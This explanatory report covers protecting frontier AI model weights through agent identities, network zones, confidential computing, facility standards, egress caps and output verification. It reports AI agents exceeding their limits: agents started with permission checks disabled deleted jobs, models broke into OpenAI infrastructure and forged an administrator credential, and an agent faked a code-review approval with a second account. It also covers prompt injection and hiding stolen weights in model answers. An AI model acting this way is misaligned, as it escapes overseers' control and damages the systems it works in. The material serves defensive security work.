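An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and using other software. If the researcher starts one from her laptop to set up the experiment, it normally runs under her login, with all her permissions. It then passes every check described so far, because its commands come from the right account on the right device. The agent may issue hundreds of commands an hour, and it may follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file that it reads.

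An AI agent may also carry out a task in a way that nobody intended. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not meant. ai.rud.is describes a more serious case from the August risk report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that it meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An identity that could delete only the jobs it had started would have prevented the damage, whatever the agent intended.

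An agent with a narrow identity gets only the permissions its task requires. It has its own name in the logs, linked to the researcher who started it. In the trick-question experiment, the agent would have two hours in which it could start jobs on one checkpoint, using code that a person has reviewed, and read one results folder. It could not open the storage, create credentials or approve requests, and any agent it started would get the same permissions or fewer.

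Large cloud services already provide most of the tools for limiting access. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains how customers' programs can use short-lived tokens to call OpenAI's models. Microsoft's cloud issues the program a token that confirms its identity and names the service the token is for. OpenAI checks this token and exchanges it for a short-lived one of its own. The program never has to store a permanent password, so an intruder who later searches the machine will not find one. The same exchange could give each agent a token for one task.

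Some services still require a permanent key, but the agent does not have to hold it. Anthropic asks outside organisations that run cyber evaluations of its models to keep API keys outside the isolated environment where the agent works. A small program outside that environment can add the key to each request the agent sends. A misbehaving agent can then still misuse the connection while it is open, but it cannot take the key and use it elsewhere.

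Short-lived credentials are only as safe as the system that issues them. OpenAI's technical report states that in the July 2026 incident that reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's models also attacked the company's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud and obtained credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test that day, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Expiry dates do not protect against an attacker who can issue new credentials. The signing key should therefore stay in dedicated hardware that signs requests but never releases the key, and only the issuing service should be able to send it requests.

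Agents also make two-party authorisation harder. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a colleague spends two minutes on each, the reviews will take six hours and forty minutes, and the colleague will probably stop reading them carefully long before the end. It is better for the colleague to approve the agent's whole set of permissions once and review only requests that fall outside it. An AI reviewer could handle more requests, and Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes. But if the same model makes and reviews a request, one hidden instruction might fool it in both roles, and shared weaknesses like this undermine layered defences.

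The second party must also be independent of the first. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to ai.rud.is, an agent used a second account it controlled to fake approval for a code change. A rule that only counts accounts would have accepted that approval. Requiring the approver to touch a hardware key is an inexpensive remedy, because software cannot press the button.

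## How are systems separated so that one break-in does not reach the weights?

Access rules protect the weights only if they apply to every route to the weights. An intruder who can connect directly to a storage server may exploit a flaw in its software and bypass the approval system. Segmentation is meant to close such direct routes.

### Seven zones and their crossings

A developer that holds weights can divide its systems into seven zones. The office network contains laptops, email and chat. Code and build systems store source code and turn it into the programs that other machines run. Researchers train and study models on the research cluster, weight storage keeps the checkpoints, and inference servers run finished models for users. Public services include the website and the entrance to the API. The management network controls the hardware in all the other zones.

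*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST draft SP 800-239, divides the data centre into four zones: access, computing, storage and management. The computing zone includes both training and inference. Splitting it into a zone for each keeps the servers that answer the public away from the machines where researchers try out new code.

| Crossing | What may pass | What enforces it |
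|---|---|---|
| Office network to code and build systems | Proposed changes to code | A login gateway that checks the user and device, and a second person's review |
| Code and build systems to research cluster and inference servers | Finished programs with a valid signature | The receiving machines, which refuse unsigned code |
| Office network to research cluster | Job requests in, results of limited size out | The job scheduler |
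| Research cluster to weight storage | Requests for one approved checkpoint, and new checkpoints from training | The storage service and a separate key server |
| Weight storage to inference servers | The encrypted model chosen for release | A key server that first checks the receiving hardware |
| Public services to inference servers | Prompts in, responses out | An AI gateway |
| Outside sources to research cluster | Screened training data and software packages | A staging area with no direct route inward |
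| Management network to hardware in every zone | Commands to start, repair and update machines | Separate cabling, dedicated administrator computers and two-party authorisation |

Firewalls between the zones block all traffic except what the teams need. Each team's needs must be written down first, and NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar*, a US government guide to zero trust, assigns that work to the teams at the start. A rule that lets the research cluster send any traffic to weight storage would, in practice, remove the separation between the two zones.

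The AI gateway carries more traffic between the separated systems than any other connection. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as a single control point that routes each request to a server, limits how many requests a user can make, filters content and records prompts and responses. It doesn't need a copy of the weights, so an attacker who takes it over can read customers' conversations and query the model but can't copy the model file from it.

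Code is harder to control because programs from the build systems run in every other zone. Attackers can also compromise those programs through third-party software. Guo and Tomlinson recount that in December 2022, attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. A signature from the developer's own build system would not have helped, because the system would have signed the malicious package too. The staging area lets the developer inspect outside packages before they reach the build.

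An intruder can use the management network to bypass all the other divisions. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the server over this network, whatever state its operating system is in. A BMC can also install firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system starts. An intruder who controls the BMCs can therefore take over servers in any zone, and may keep that access even after an administrator wipes the disks and reinstalls all the software.

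The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating this network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive class of system. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that stolen weights could also leave through it, because it is a second network attached to the same machines. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration with the chip maker NVIDIA in which compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without being visible to ordinary security tools. Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

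### One stolen credential in two networks

Suppose an attacker steals the login of an engineer who works on the payment system. In a flat network, where any machine can contact any other, the theft could go like this:

1. The attacker logs in to the company network as the engineer, scans it, and finds a build server with an unpatched flaw.
2. On the build server, the attacker finds the credential that the server uses to install programs on the research cluster.
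3. With that credential, the attacker starts a program on a training machine. The machine can read the shared checkpoint folder, because training jobs have to.
4. The program copies the newest checkpoint to a machine with an internet connection.

The engineer had no permission to read the weights, but the attacker did not need it, because each step used a connection that already existed for a legitimate reason.

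In a divided network, the attacker has to work through the engineer's laptop, because the login gateway accepts only company-managed devices. From there, the gateway gives access to email, chat and the payment system's code. The scan finds no build server, because the firewall lets through only proposed code changes, and the laptop has no route to weight storage or the management network. The attacker is confined to the office network with one engineer's messages and files, and the blocked connections give someone a reason to check the laptop.

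The attacker's best remaining route is to hide a backdoor in a code change and hope the reviewer approves it. Even then, the backdoor would run in the payment system, which has no connection to the weights. A researcher's login would be more useful, because it can start jobs on the research cluster. The attacker would still need one of the researcher's colleagues to approve access to a checkpoint, and could take out only as much data as the scheduler allows.

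Separation greatly reduces the number of machines that can give an attacker a route to the weights. If each of 500 laptops has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 99 percent (1 − 0.99^500). In a flat network, an attacker can start from any one of them. If only five administrator computers can reach the management network, and each has the same 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker gets at least one is about 5 percent.

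Each zone needs its own administrator accounts, because an attacker who took over an account that can change the firewalls in every zone could open them all. Copies of the weights kept outside the protected zones also defeat the separation. The FAR.AI talk *Security* mentions that some developers' researchers still have weights on their own laptops, although the speaker expected this to become less common.

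### Encrypting the weights and checking the machine

Developers can encrypt stored weights so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. The storage service typically encrypts each checkpoint with its own key, and a separate key server encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves dedicated hardware. A machine that needs the checkpoint must request its key from the key server, which should have different administrators from the storage service.

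Encryption in storage does not protect weights in use, because a server has to decrypt them to compute with them. An administrator of an ordinary server can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine whose memory the hardware hides from all other software, including the operating system.

The key server still needs to know that it is dealing with a real TEE and not a program that imitates one. Remote attestation gives it evidence, roughly as follows:

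1. During manufacture, the chip maker puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware records a digital fingerprint of the firmware and software that it loads.
3. The key server sends a random number, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints.
5. The key server checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the fingerprints against a list of approved versions.
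6. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can open. The TEE then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes this sequence, in which the model's owner checks the environment before releasing the key. An NVIDIA reference design applies the same sequence to models that run on a customer's own machines at its premises, while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, notes that the report strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 when it is available.

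Attestation identifies the software on a machine but cannot show that the software is safe. If the approved serving program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the key server will keep approving it. A TEE also does not protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude insecure backups from the scope of their white paper on confidential inference.

Today's AI chips support only part of what the strictest designs need. NVIDIA offers confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Blackwell relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code. A flaw in the main processor could therefore expose weights on the AI chip. The paper calls for the AI chip to enforce its own isolation, so that it can deny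 access to the rest of the server even when an attacker controls the server.

They also found that current products do not stop "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to get data out. Firmware might prevent these attacks by allowing operations only in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does on another type of AI chip. Alternatively, developers could merge the operations into larger blocks and check in advance that no combination of blocks can leak data. They would not need the chip maker's help, but their software might become more complicated.

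An attacker with physical access to a server can also extract secret keys from its encrypted memory traffic. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they put a small circuit board between a server's memory and its main processor and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption produced the same output each time the same value was written to the same address, so the researchers could look for repeated patterns and work out secret keys.

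An attacker who takes an attestation key this way can make an unprotected machine look protected, and a key server that accepts the forged attestation will send that machine the key to the weights. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, because it depends on the main processor. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a remote intruder or a cloud administrator working through software than against a technician who can open the server. A developer that rents machines has to rely on the cloud company to control who enters the building.

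Some companies want to use the same kind of evidence to tie weights to particular machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on one such scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, so it did not test the hardware the scheme depends on.

### Three designs from 2026

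The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI developers, data-centre operators and government specialists, published version 0.1 of its SL5 standard in March 2026. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, when a developer that had prepared could switch to that level within six months. Security officials at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, although the task force says this does not mean they endorse the whole document.

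The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy measures that US agencies use. Many entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One entry requires an organisation to identify certain devices before letting them connect, but lets the organisation choose which devices. The overlay fills in this blank with the AI chips that handle weights and adds guidance on how to verify their identity. An organisation that already follows SP 800-53 can therefore see what SL5 would add.

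Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. A developer can change a firewall rule in an afternoon, but it cannot add a security feature to a chip that is already in production, or easily rebuild a finished data centre to block radio signals. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to give chip makers their requirements while the chips are still being designed. Later versions will add the many other measures that the full standard needs.

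The design starts with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are smaller "Weight Enclaves", the only places where programs can read the weights directly. Every program must be tested and signed before it runs in an enclave, and nobody can write code interactively there. Researchers, and AI models that run their own experiments, try out new code in confined machines elsewhere on the network.

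The buildings are also divided into zones. Equipment with any network path to protected information has to stay in a Red Zone, a windowless enclosure with no wireless devices. Its double-door entrances stop one person from following another in. Equipment in Black Zones has no such path, even if it is in the same building. The rules are adapted from those for US intelligence facilities. Racks that process protected models also need metal shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding is meant to stop spies from reconstructing data from the equipment's emissions and to stop an AI model from varying those emissions to send messages.

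The air-gapped network has no publicly accessible parts, so a company could not serve ordinary customers from it. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more used internally than sold to customers. For a developer that depends on API sales, this form of SL5 would protect an internal model but leave the commercial one with weaker defences.

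RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers the protection of models after training has finished. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in one direction only. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Because the receiving side has no transmitter, no software fault or stolen password can send data back.

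A data diode carries data in only one direction, so a system that uses diodes needs one path for prompts and another for responses. Diodes also rule out the acknowledgements that ordinary networks use to confirm delivery. The sender has to repeat data or add error-correcting codes, and it can't confirm that the data arrived.

RAND also wants the rules for moving data between parts to be formally verified. This means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a related RAND-funded project that will use AI to attempt a proof for about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program for encrypted network connections. The proof would cover only the opening exchange, in which two machines agree on keys. Because every extra feature adds to what must be proved, designers have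 a strong reason to keep the crossings between zones small.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) sets out how to protect an AI data centre from a hostile state. Steve Comer, a RAND researcher, and William Young, a consultant, list the steps the data centre must carry out, remove every unnecessary one, and only then choose controls. They argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". Their inference design has fixed software, no networking and very few staff on site, and it runs a service that can tolerate delays. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects, but few commercial customers would accept its limits.

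NIST's SP 800-239 has a wider scope and is less demanding. In it, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the older guidance misses. They leave buildings, power, staff and suppliers to separate work. The July 2026 draft was open for comment until late September and contains recommendations but no detailed list of requirements yet.

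| | SL5 standard, version 0.1 | RAND's inference data centre | NIST SP 800-239 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models | Training and serving, often for several customers |
| Outside connections | None | Limited, through one-way links | Gateways, with rate limits at some high-security sites |
| Software | Signed code only, near the weights | Fixed | Varied and changing, with checks at start-up |
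| Form | Partial draft standard | Design strategy | Threat analysis and recommendations |

All three designs assume that an attacker may already control part of the system, and they concentrate protection on a small number of crossings between its parts. The SL5 standard and the NIST draft both rely on hardware that can prove what software it started with. The designs differ mainly in how much ordinary use they give up. NIST tries to secure data centres as companies run them now, whereas RAND and the SL5 Task Force remove features until the rest is small enough to defend. The second approach is more convincing against the most capable states, because a general-purpose data centre contains far more software than anybody can check. None of the three documents reports a test of a finished facility against skilled attackers.

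Most developers will first need something between the NIST draft and SL5. RAND is working on a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The agenda for a July workshop on AI data-centre security (NIST, 2026) includes a talk on the standard by RAND's Jair Aguirre, along with talks on the SL5 overlay and on a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

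### What ordinary data-centre standards miss

Organisations can choose from many security standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used ones with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It found that many of their measures are still essential, but none of the standards was written for AI training. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, and Guo and Tomlinson also report that no established standard exists for AI data centres.

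Checkpoints are one of the gaps. Each is a portable copy of the model, but to an ordinary data-centre operator it looks like a backup, which has to be complete and quick to restore. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 60 days produces 1,440, and an intruder needs only one from late in the run. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, with strong controls on access and on changes to the files. Controls on changes matter because an attacker who can alter a checkpoint could sabotage the model without stealing it.

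The operators have a good reason to want fast access. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run that has taken weeks. If a restart at night has to wait for a person's approval, thousands of expensive chips sit idle. Access for automatic restarts can still be limited if the training job can read only the latest checkpoint from its own run and cannot delete older ones. Deleting unneeded checkpoints would also leave less to steal.

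Monitoring is the other large gap. Ordinary standards assume that most dangerous traffic enters or leaves the building, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic passes between chips, over high-speed networks that often have no point where a security device could inspect it. If 10,000 chips could each send 400 gigabits a second, inspecting all of that traffic would take 4,000 firewalls that each handle a terabit a second, and any delay they added would slow training.

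A developer can instead monitor the slower places around the cluster, such as job launches, checkpoint reads and management commands. This would probably catch an intruder who enters or leaves through them, but it reveals little about one already moving between training machines. Security staff also hesitate to shut down a cluster on a weak suspicion, because lost computing time is expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests starting from the strictest standard set of SP 800-53 measures and adding an overlay for training clusters. The SL5 Task Force takes the same approach.

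### Training across several sites

Developers increasingly want to train one model in several data centres, because a single site may not have enough power. Microsoft, for example, links distant data centres with dedicated optical fibre so that they can work on the same model almost in real time. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic on these links.

The SL5 standard keeps each Weight Enclave in one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Staff must carry larger data transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites impossible, or force developers to do it very differently.

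A limit on outgoing data that is strict enough to stop theft would also stop the simplest form of shared training, in which sites exchange an update for every weight after each step. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, each update is 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If a step takes ten seconds, the link has to carry about 4.5 terabits a second. Kimi K3's published file is 1.56 terabytes, so the same link could send out the whole model in about three seconds.

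Couriers carrying drives between sites can move enough data for training, but they can't deliver it often enough. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which sites exchange updates once a day. If each step took ten seconds, each site would take 8,640 steps between deliveries, and the sites' copies of the model could become very different. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, let separate groups of machines work for about 500 steps between exchanges, which would still require about 17 deliveries a day at the same step time.

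The alternative is to allow an encrypted network link. The SL5 standard permits links between buildings elsewhere on the air-gapped network if the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose it. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several such devices in a row would keep out a capable state, and have asked for evidence that could change the rule. Even if the encryption held, it would protect the traffic only between the sites. An intruder who had taken over the training machines at one site would receive the updates already decrypted, and could use the link to attack the other site.

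## Can limits on outgoing data keep the weights from leaving?

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out. Most stolen data, such as a customer database or an executive's email, can leave in seconds, but the weights of a frontier model take up a terabyte or more. If the developer limits how much data can leave the protected machines each second, the theft becomes slow and the security team has time to notice it. Engineers call this limit on outgoing data an egress cap.

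### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The time a thief needs is

time = size of the weights ÷ (compression ratio × outgoing rate)

The compression ratio is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Sending it uncompressed would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, 12 days at 1 megabyte per second, and 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size cuts these times to about 3 minutes, 3 days and 29 days.

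The delay helps only if somebody detects the thief in the meantime. If the chance of detection is 5 percent a day, the security team would find half of all intruders within about 14 days, which matches the overall median in Mandiant's investigations. A thief who needs 116 days would finish undetected about 0.3 percent of the time, and one who needs 12 days more than half of the time. But Mandiant's median for espionage was 122 days, and at that rate of detection even the 116-day theft has a slightly better than even chance of finishing undetected. A cap therefore needs an alarm, for example one that goes off when traffic stays near the limit for no known reason.

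The cap must be enforced by equipment that the intruder does not control. A limit in the software of the servers that run the model gives no protection once the intruder has taken over those servers, so RAND's SL4 includes a physical limit. The cap must also apply to the total across all outgoing connections. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a theft in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server sent only 1 kilobyte per second, which would hardly stand out on any one machine, the servers would together leak a terabyte of weights in about 28 hours.

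### Why the cap cannot be very low

A developer that sells access to a model has to send its answers to customers. A service that emits a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes per second, or a terabyte in about three days. Any lower cap would cut off paying customers, so this developer cannot set one low enough to make theft take 12 days, let alone 116.

A thief cannot take over the whole connection, because customers would soon complain. But the cap has to allow for the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at other times. If the cap is 10 megabytes per second and average traffic is 4, the thief can use the spare 6 and finish in under two days without delaying any answers. A cap that rises and falls with expected traffic through the day leaves less spare capacity. The developer can also block everything except answers to customers' prompts, so that the thief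 has to hide the weights inside answers.

Estimates for real services are rough. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, guess that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a cap alone would delay theft of the weights by about one day. They got the traffic figure by quadrupling the volume at OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. A reader using other published figures put both the daily text from one data centre and the size of a model at between 1 and 10 terabytes. Either way, a few days of legitimate traffic is about as large as the model.

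Speech and video make the problem much worse. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes ten pages of text a day for an average user, which is about 30 kilobytes. The same user might also listen to half an hour of generated speech, which takes 7.2 megabytes at 32 kilobits per second, or 240 times as much. A developer could avoid most of this extra data by sending only text through the cap and converting it to speech outside the cap with a less valuable model.

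### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for egress caps in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He thought the basic idea was already well known, but extended it by considering a limit on the total amount of data as well as the rate. If a model sends out less data over its working life than its own weights contain, the developer can set a total limit that prevents a full copy from leaving over the network, however long an intruder stays. Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that this could cheaply force attackers to break the data centre's physical security instead, and a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence.

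He thought the total might be small enough because a developer whose model generates vastly more text in use than it was trained on would usually do better to spend more on training. The tokens a top model generates should therefore exceed its training tokens by no more than a factor of ten or a hundred, and may well be fewer. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens generated should be very roughly comparable to the number of parameters. Most of the text a model processes is also in prompts, which never need to leave the data centre.

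Greenblatt applied this to a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If each token compresses to 0.1 bits, the books come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. But Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits unlikely without further measures, and an experiment by Fabien Roger for the same post only got somewhat below 1 bit per token. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights.

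The estimate also relied on models continuing to grow. Greenblatt later wrote that the idea looked somewhat less compelling because developers had moved towards smaller models. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, is about a sixtieth of the size he imagined. However, many models now reason at length before they answer, and the developer does not have to send that reasoning to the customer, which makes the idea more compelling.

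Staff use also counts towards the total. A researcher who runs thousands of test prompts and downloads the logs to an office computer may account for more outgoing data than many customers do. Greenblatt suggested moving such work to a neighbouring data centre with its own cap.

### Making the answers smaller

The compression in Greenblatt's plan uses two copies of a weaker model, one inside the cap and one outside. Both copies predict the next token of the answer, and the inside copy sends only enough information to correct the prediction. A token that the weak model gave a 90 percent chance takes about 0.15 bits to send, and one that it gave a 1 percent chance takes 6.6 bits. The outside copy is exposed, so it has to be a model whose theft the developer could tolerate.

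Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this compression on real chatbot conversations. With the small open model Mistral-7B as the predictor, answers shrank to 18 percent of their original size. Adding small sets of extra weights, each trained on a particular subject, reduced this to about 10 percent when the system had to choose the subject from the prompt alone. A terabyte of daily output then becomes 100 gigabytes, so a theft that would have taken one day takes ten.

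Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tried methods that change the wording. On mathematics and coding problems, asking the model to restate its answer as briefly as possible reduced its size to about 3 percent. In the most extreme version, a small model attempts the problem, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions, and corrects its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave. This closed between 7 and 72 percent of the gap between the two models, depending on the test. A customer who pays for the large model would not accept that result, and the researchers say the method is not ready for production.

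Compression this strong also needs a different way of sending data. Customers expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so the service sends many small messages. At 0.1 bits per token, ten tokens from each of 128 conversations take up 128 bits, while the standard addressing information on an internet message takes up at least 320 bits. Greenblatt therefore assumed that developers would write their own protocol.

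### What Anthropic has put in place

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls as part of ASL-3. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and the security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. Anthropic's report on ASL-3 describes these controls as more experimental than the company's other measures. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights before detection would be "very difficult", even for an intruder who had already compromised much else. To set any limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which had the more immediate benefit of helping it detect and respond to attacks.

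By February 2026 Anthropic claimed only that the controls made large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" more time-consuming and easier to detect. The controls were still on Anthropic's list in August, according to ai.rud.is. The company has not published the rate of outgoing data it allows, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

Anthropic also regards the caps as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company doubted such networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to put some systems that run models into isolated environments soon.

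### A smaller file leaves sooner

A thief can steal a model by sending less data than the published file contains. A developer that compresses a model to run it cheaply needs the smaller version to work straight away, but a thief can take a damaged copy and pay to repair it later, for far less than the cost of training a model from scratch. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the file can get when it can be repaired afterwards.

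Brown and colleagues reduced Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After repair, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was only 1.6 percent lower. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. For a model already stored at one byte per parameter, the compression would be about 7-fold.

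They also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, might go down to 0.1 bits per parameter. This figure comes from comparing the compressed numbers with the originals, and is an extrapolation from the tests on working models. For the trillion-parameter example, the times are:

| Outgoing rate | 8 bits per parameter | 1.15 bits (tested on a small model) | 0.1 bits (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
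| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 4 megabytes per second | 3 days | 10 hours | 52 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 40 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 17 days | 35 hours |

The middle column is based on one small model. When Brown and colleagues compressed the larger Qwen2-7B to 1.52 bits and repaired it with a twentieth as much data, it scored 48.5 percent on the same test, where guessing would score about 25. A thief would also have to compress the weights on the developer's machines, and the developer may notice the computing time. Still, a developer should not base its cap on the full size of the file. If the thief can compress the weights sevenfold, the ten-day theft takes a day and a half, and the tenfold gain from compressing answers almost disappears.

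Brown and colleagues studied three defences. The developer can alter the weights to make them harder to compress. It can use a moving-target defence, which makes the weights harder to find by repeatedly changing the system the intruder has studied. It can also put a forensic watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies them later. They favour the watermark because it is cheap and reasonably robust, but it doesn't stop the theft and is useful only if investigators can examine the stolen model. They may be able to do so if a criminal sells copies, but probably not if an intelligence agency runs the model in secret.

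### Checking whether answers hide the weights

If the developer lets only the model's answers leave the servers, a thief who controls those servers has to hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Sending the weights as rows of numbers would be easy to spot. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed having a second language model look for improbable text, which would also catch gibberish. But a thief can still encode data in the word choices of natural sentences, for instance by using "begin" for a 0 and "start" for a 1.

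Rinberg and colleagues found a stricter test. At each step a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one with the help of a random number. The random numbers all come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get almost the same answer, and a thief who changes "begin" to "start" has departed from it. The check works like this:

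1. The entrance to the API records each prompt, answer and seed, and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the answer together through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the probabilities at every position in one pass.
4. Using the seed, it estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token in the answer.
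5. It flags any token whose likelihood falls below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold on honest traffic, to keep false alarms at a rate it can accept.

The two runs do not match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible token at about 2 percent of positions, and a thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only there. If there are two plausible tokens at each of those positions, the thief can send an average of 0.02 bits per token, about 0.1 percent of the 17 bits possible with a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

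The measured limit is somewhat looser. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models tested, less than 0.5 percent of the maximum data could get through. A theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper bound for any method of hiding data, so a real thief should get less out. But the slowdown is measured against a thief who can fill the whole connection with stolen data. If a careful thief who has to write natural text could already hide only 1 bit per token, verification would slow that thief by a factor of about 12.

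False alarms could be a serious problem. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as less than 1 percent in its abstract and as 0.01 percent in its main text. If a service emits a million tokens a second and checks 1 percent of them, a 1 percent rate would mean up to 100 false alarms a second, and a 0.01 percent rate about one. No team can investigate that many alarms individually, so the developer has to add up the scores for each customer, machine or period and look for patterns. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of grouping to the developer because the best one depends on how the thief spreads the data.

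Checking answers takes fairly little computing. The verification server reads a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token, which takes roughly a third to a fifth of the computing per token, although it also has to process the prompt again. Checking a small sample is often enough. A terabyte of text a day, in messages of 2 kilobytes, is 500 million messages. If 1 percent of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 0.02 percent of all messages will contain about 1,000 that do. Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right model would give stronger assurance, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

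Checking a sample of answers reveals a theft only after some of the data has left. To block altered answers, the developer would have to check every answer before sending it, which would cost much more and cause some delay for the customer. The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, so it is another machine to protect. Because it does not have to be fast, the developer can keep it almost completely isolated.

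The bound holds only if the intruder cannot control the verification server, alter the logs, predict which answers the server will check, or send signals another way, such as through the timing of messages. Rinberg and colleagues tested only ordinary chat prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. A thief could look for prompts that leave more positions open, and nobody yet knows how much that would help. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers.

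In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype of this idea that runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic to detect changes made in transit. It has found one rare, harmless fault this way. The company has not published a detection rate or a limit on leakage for the prototype.

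### What no cap touches

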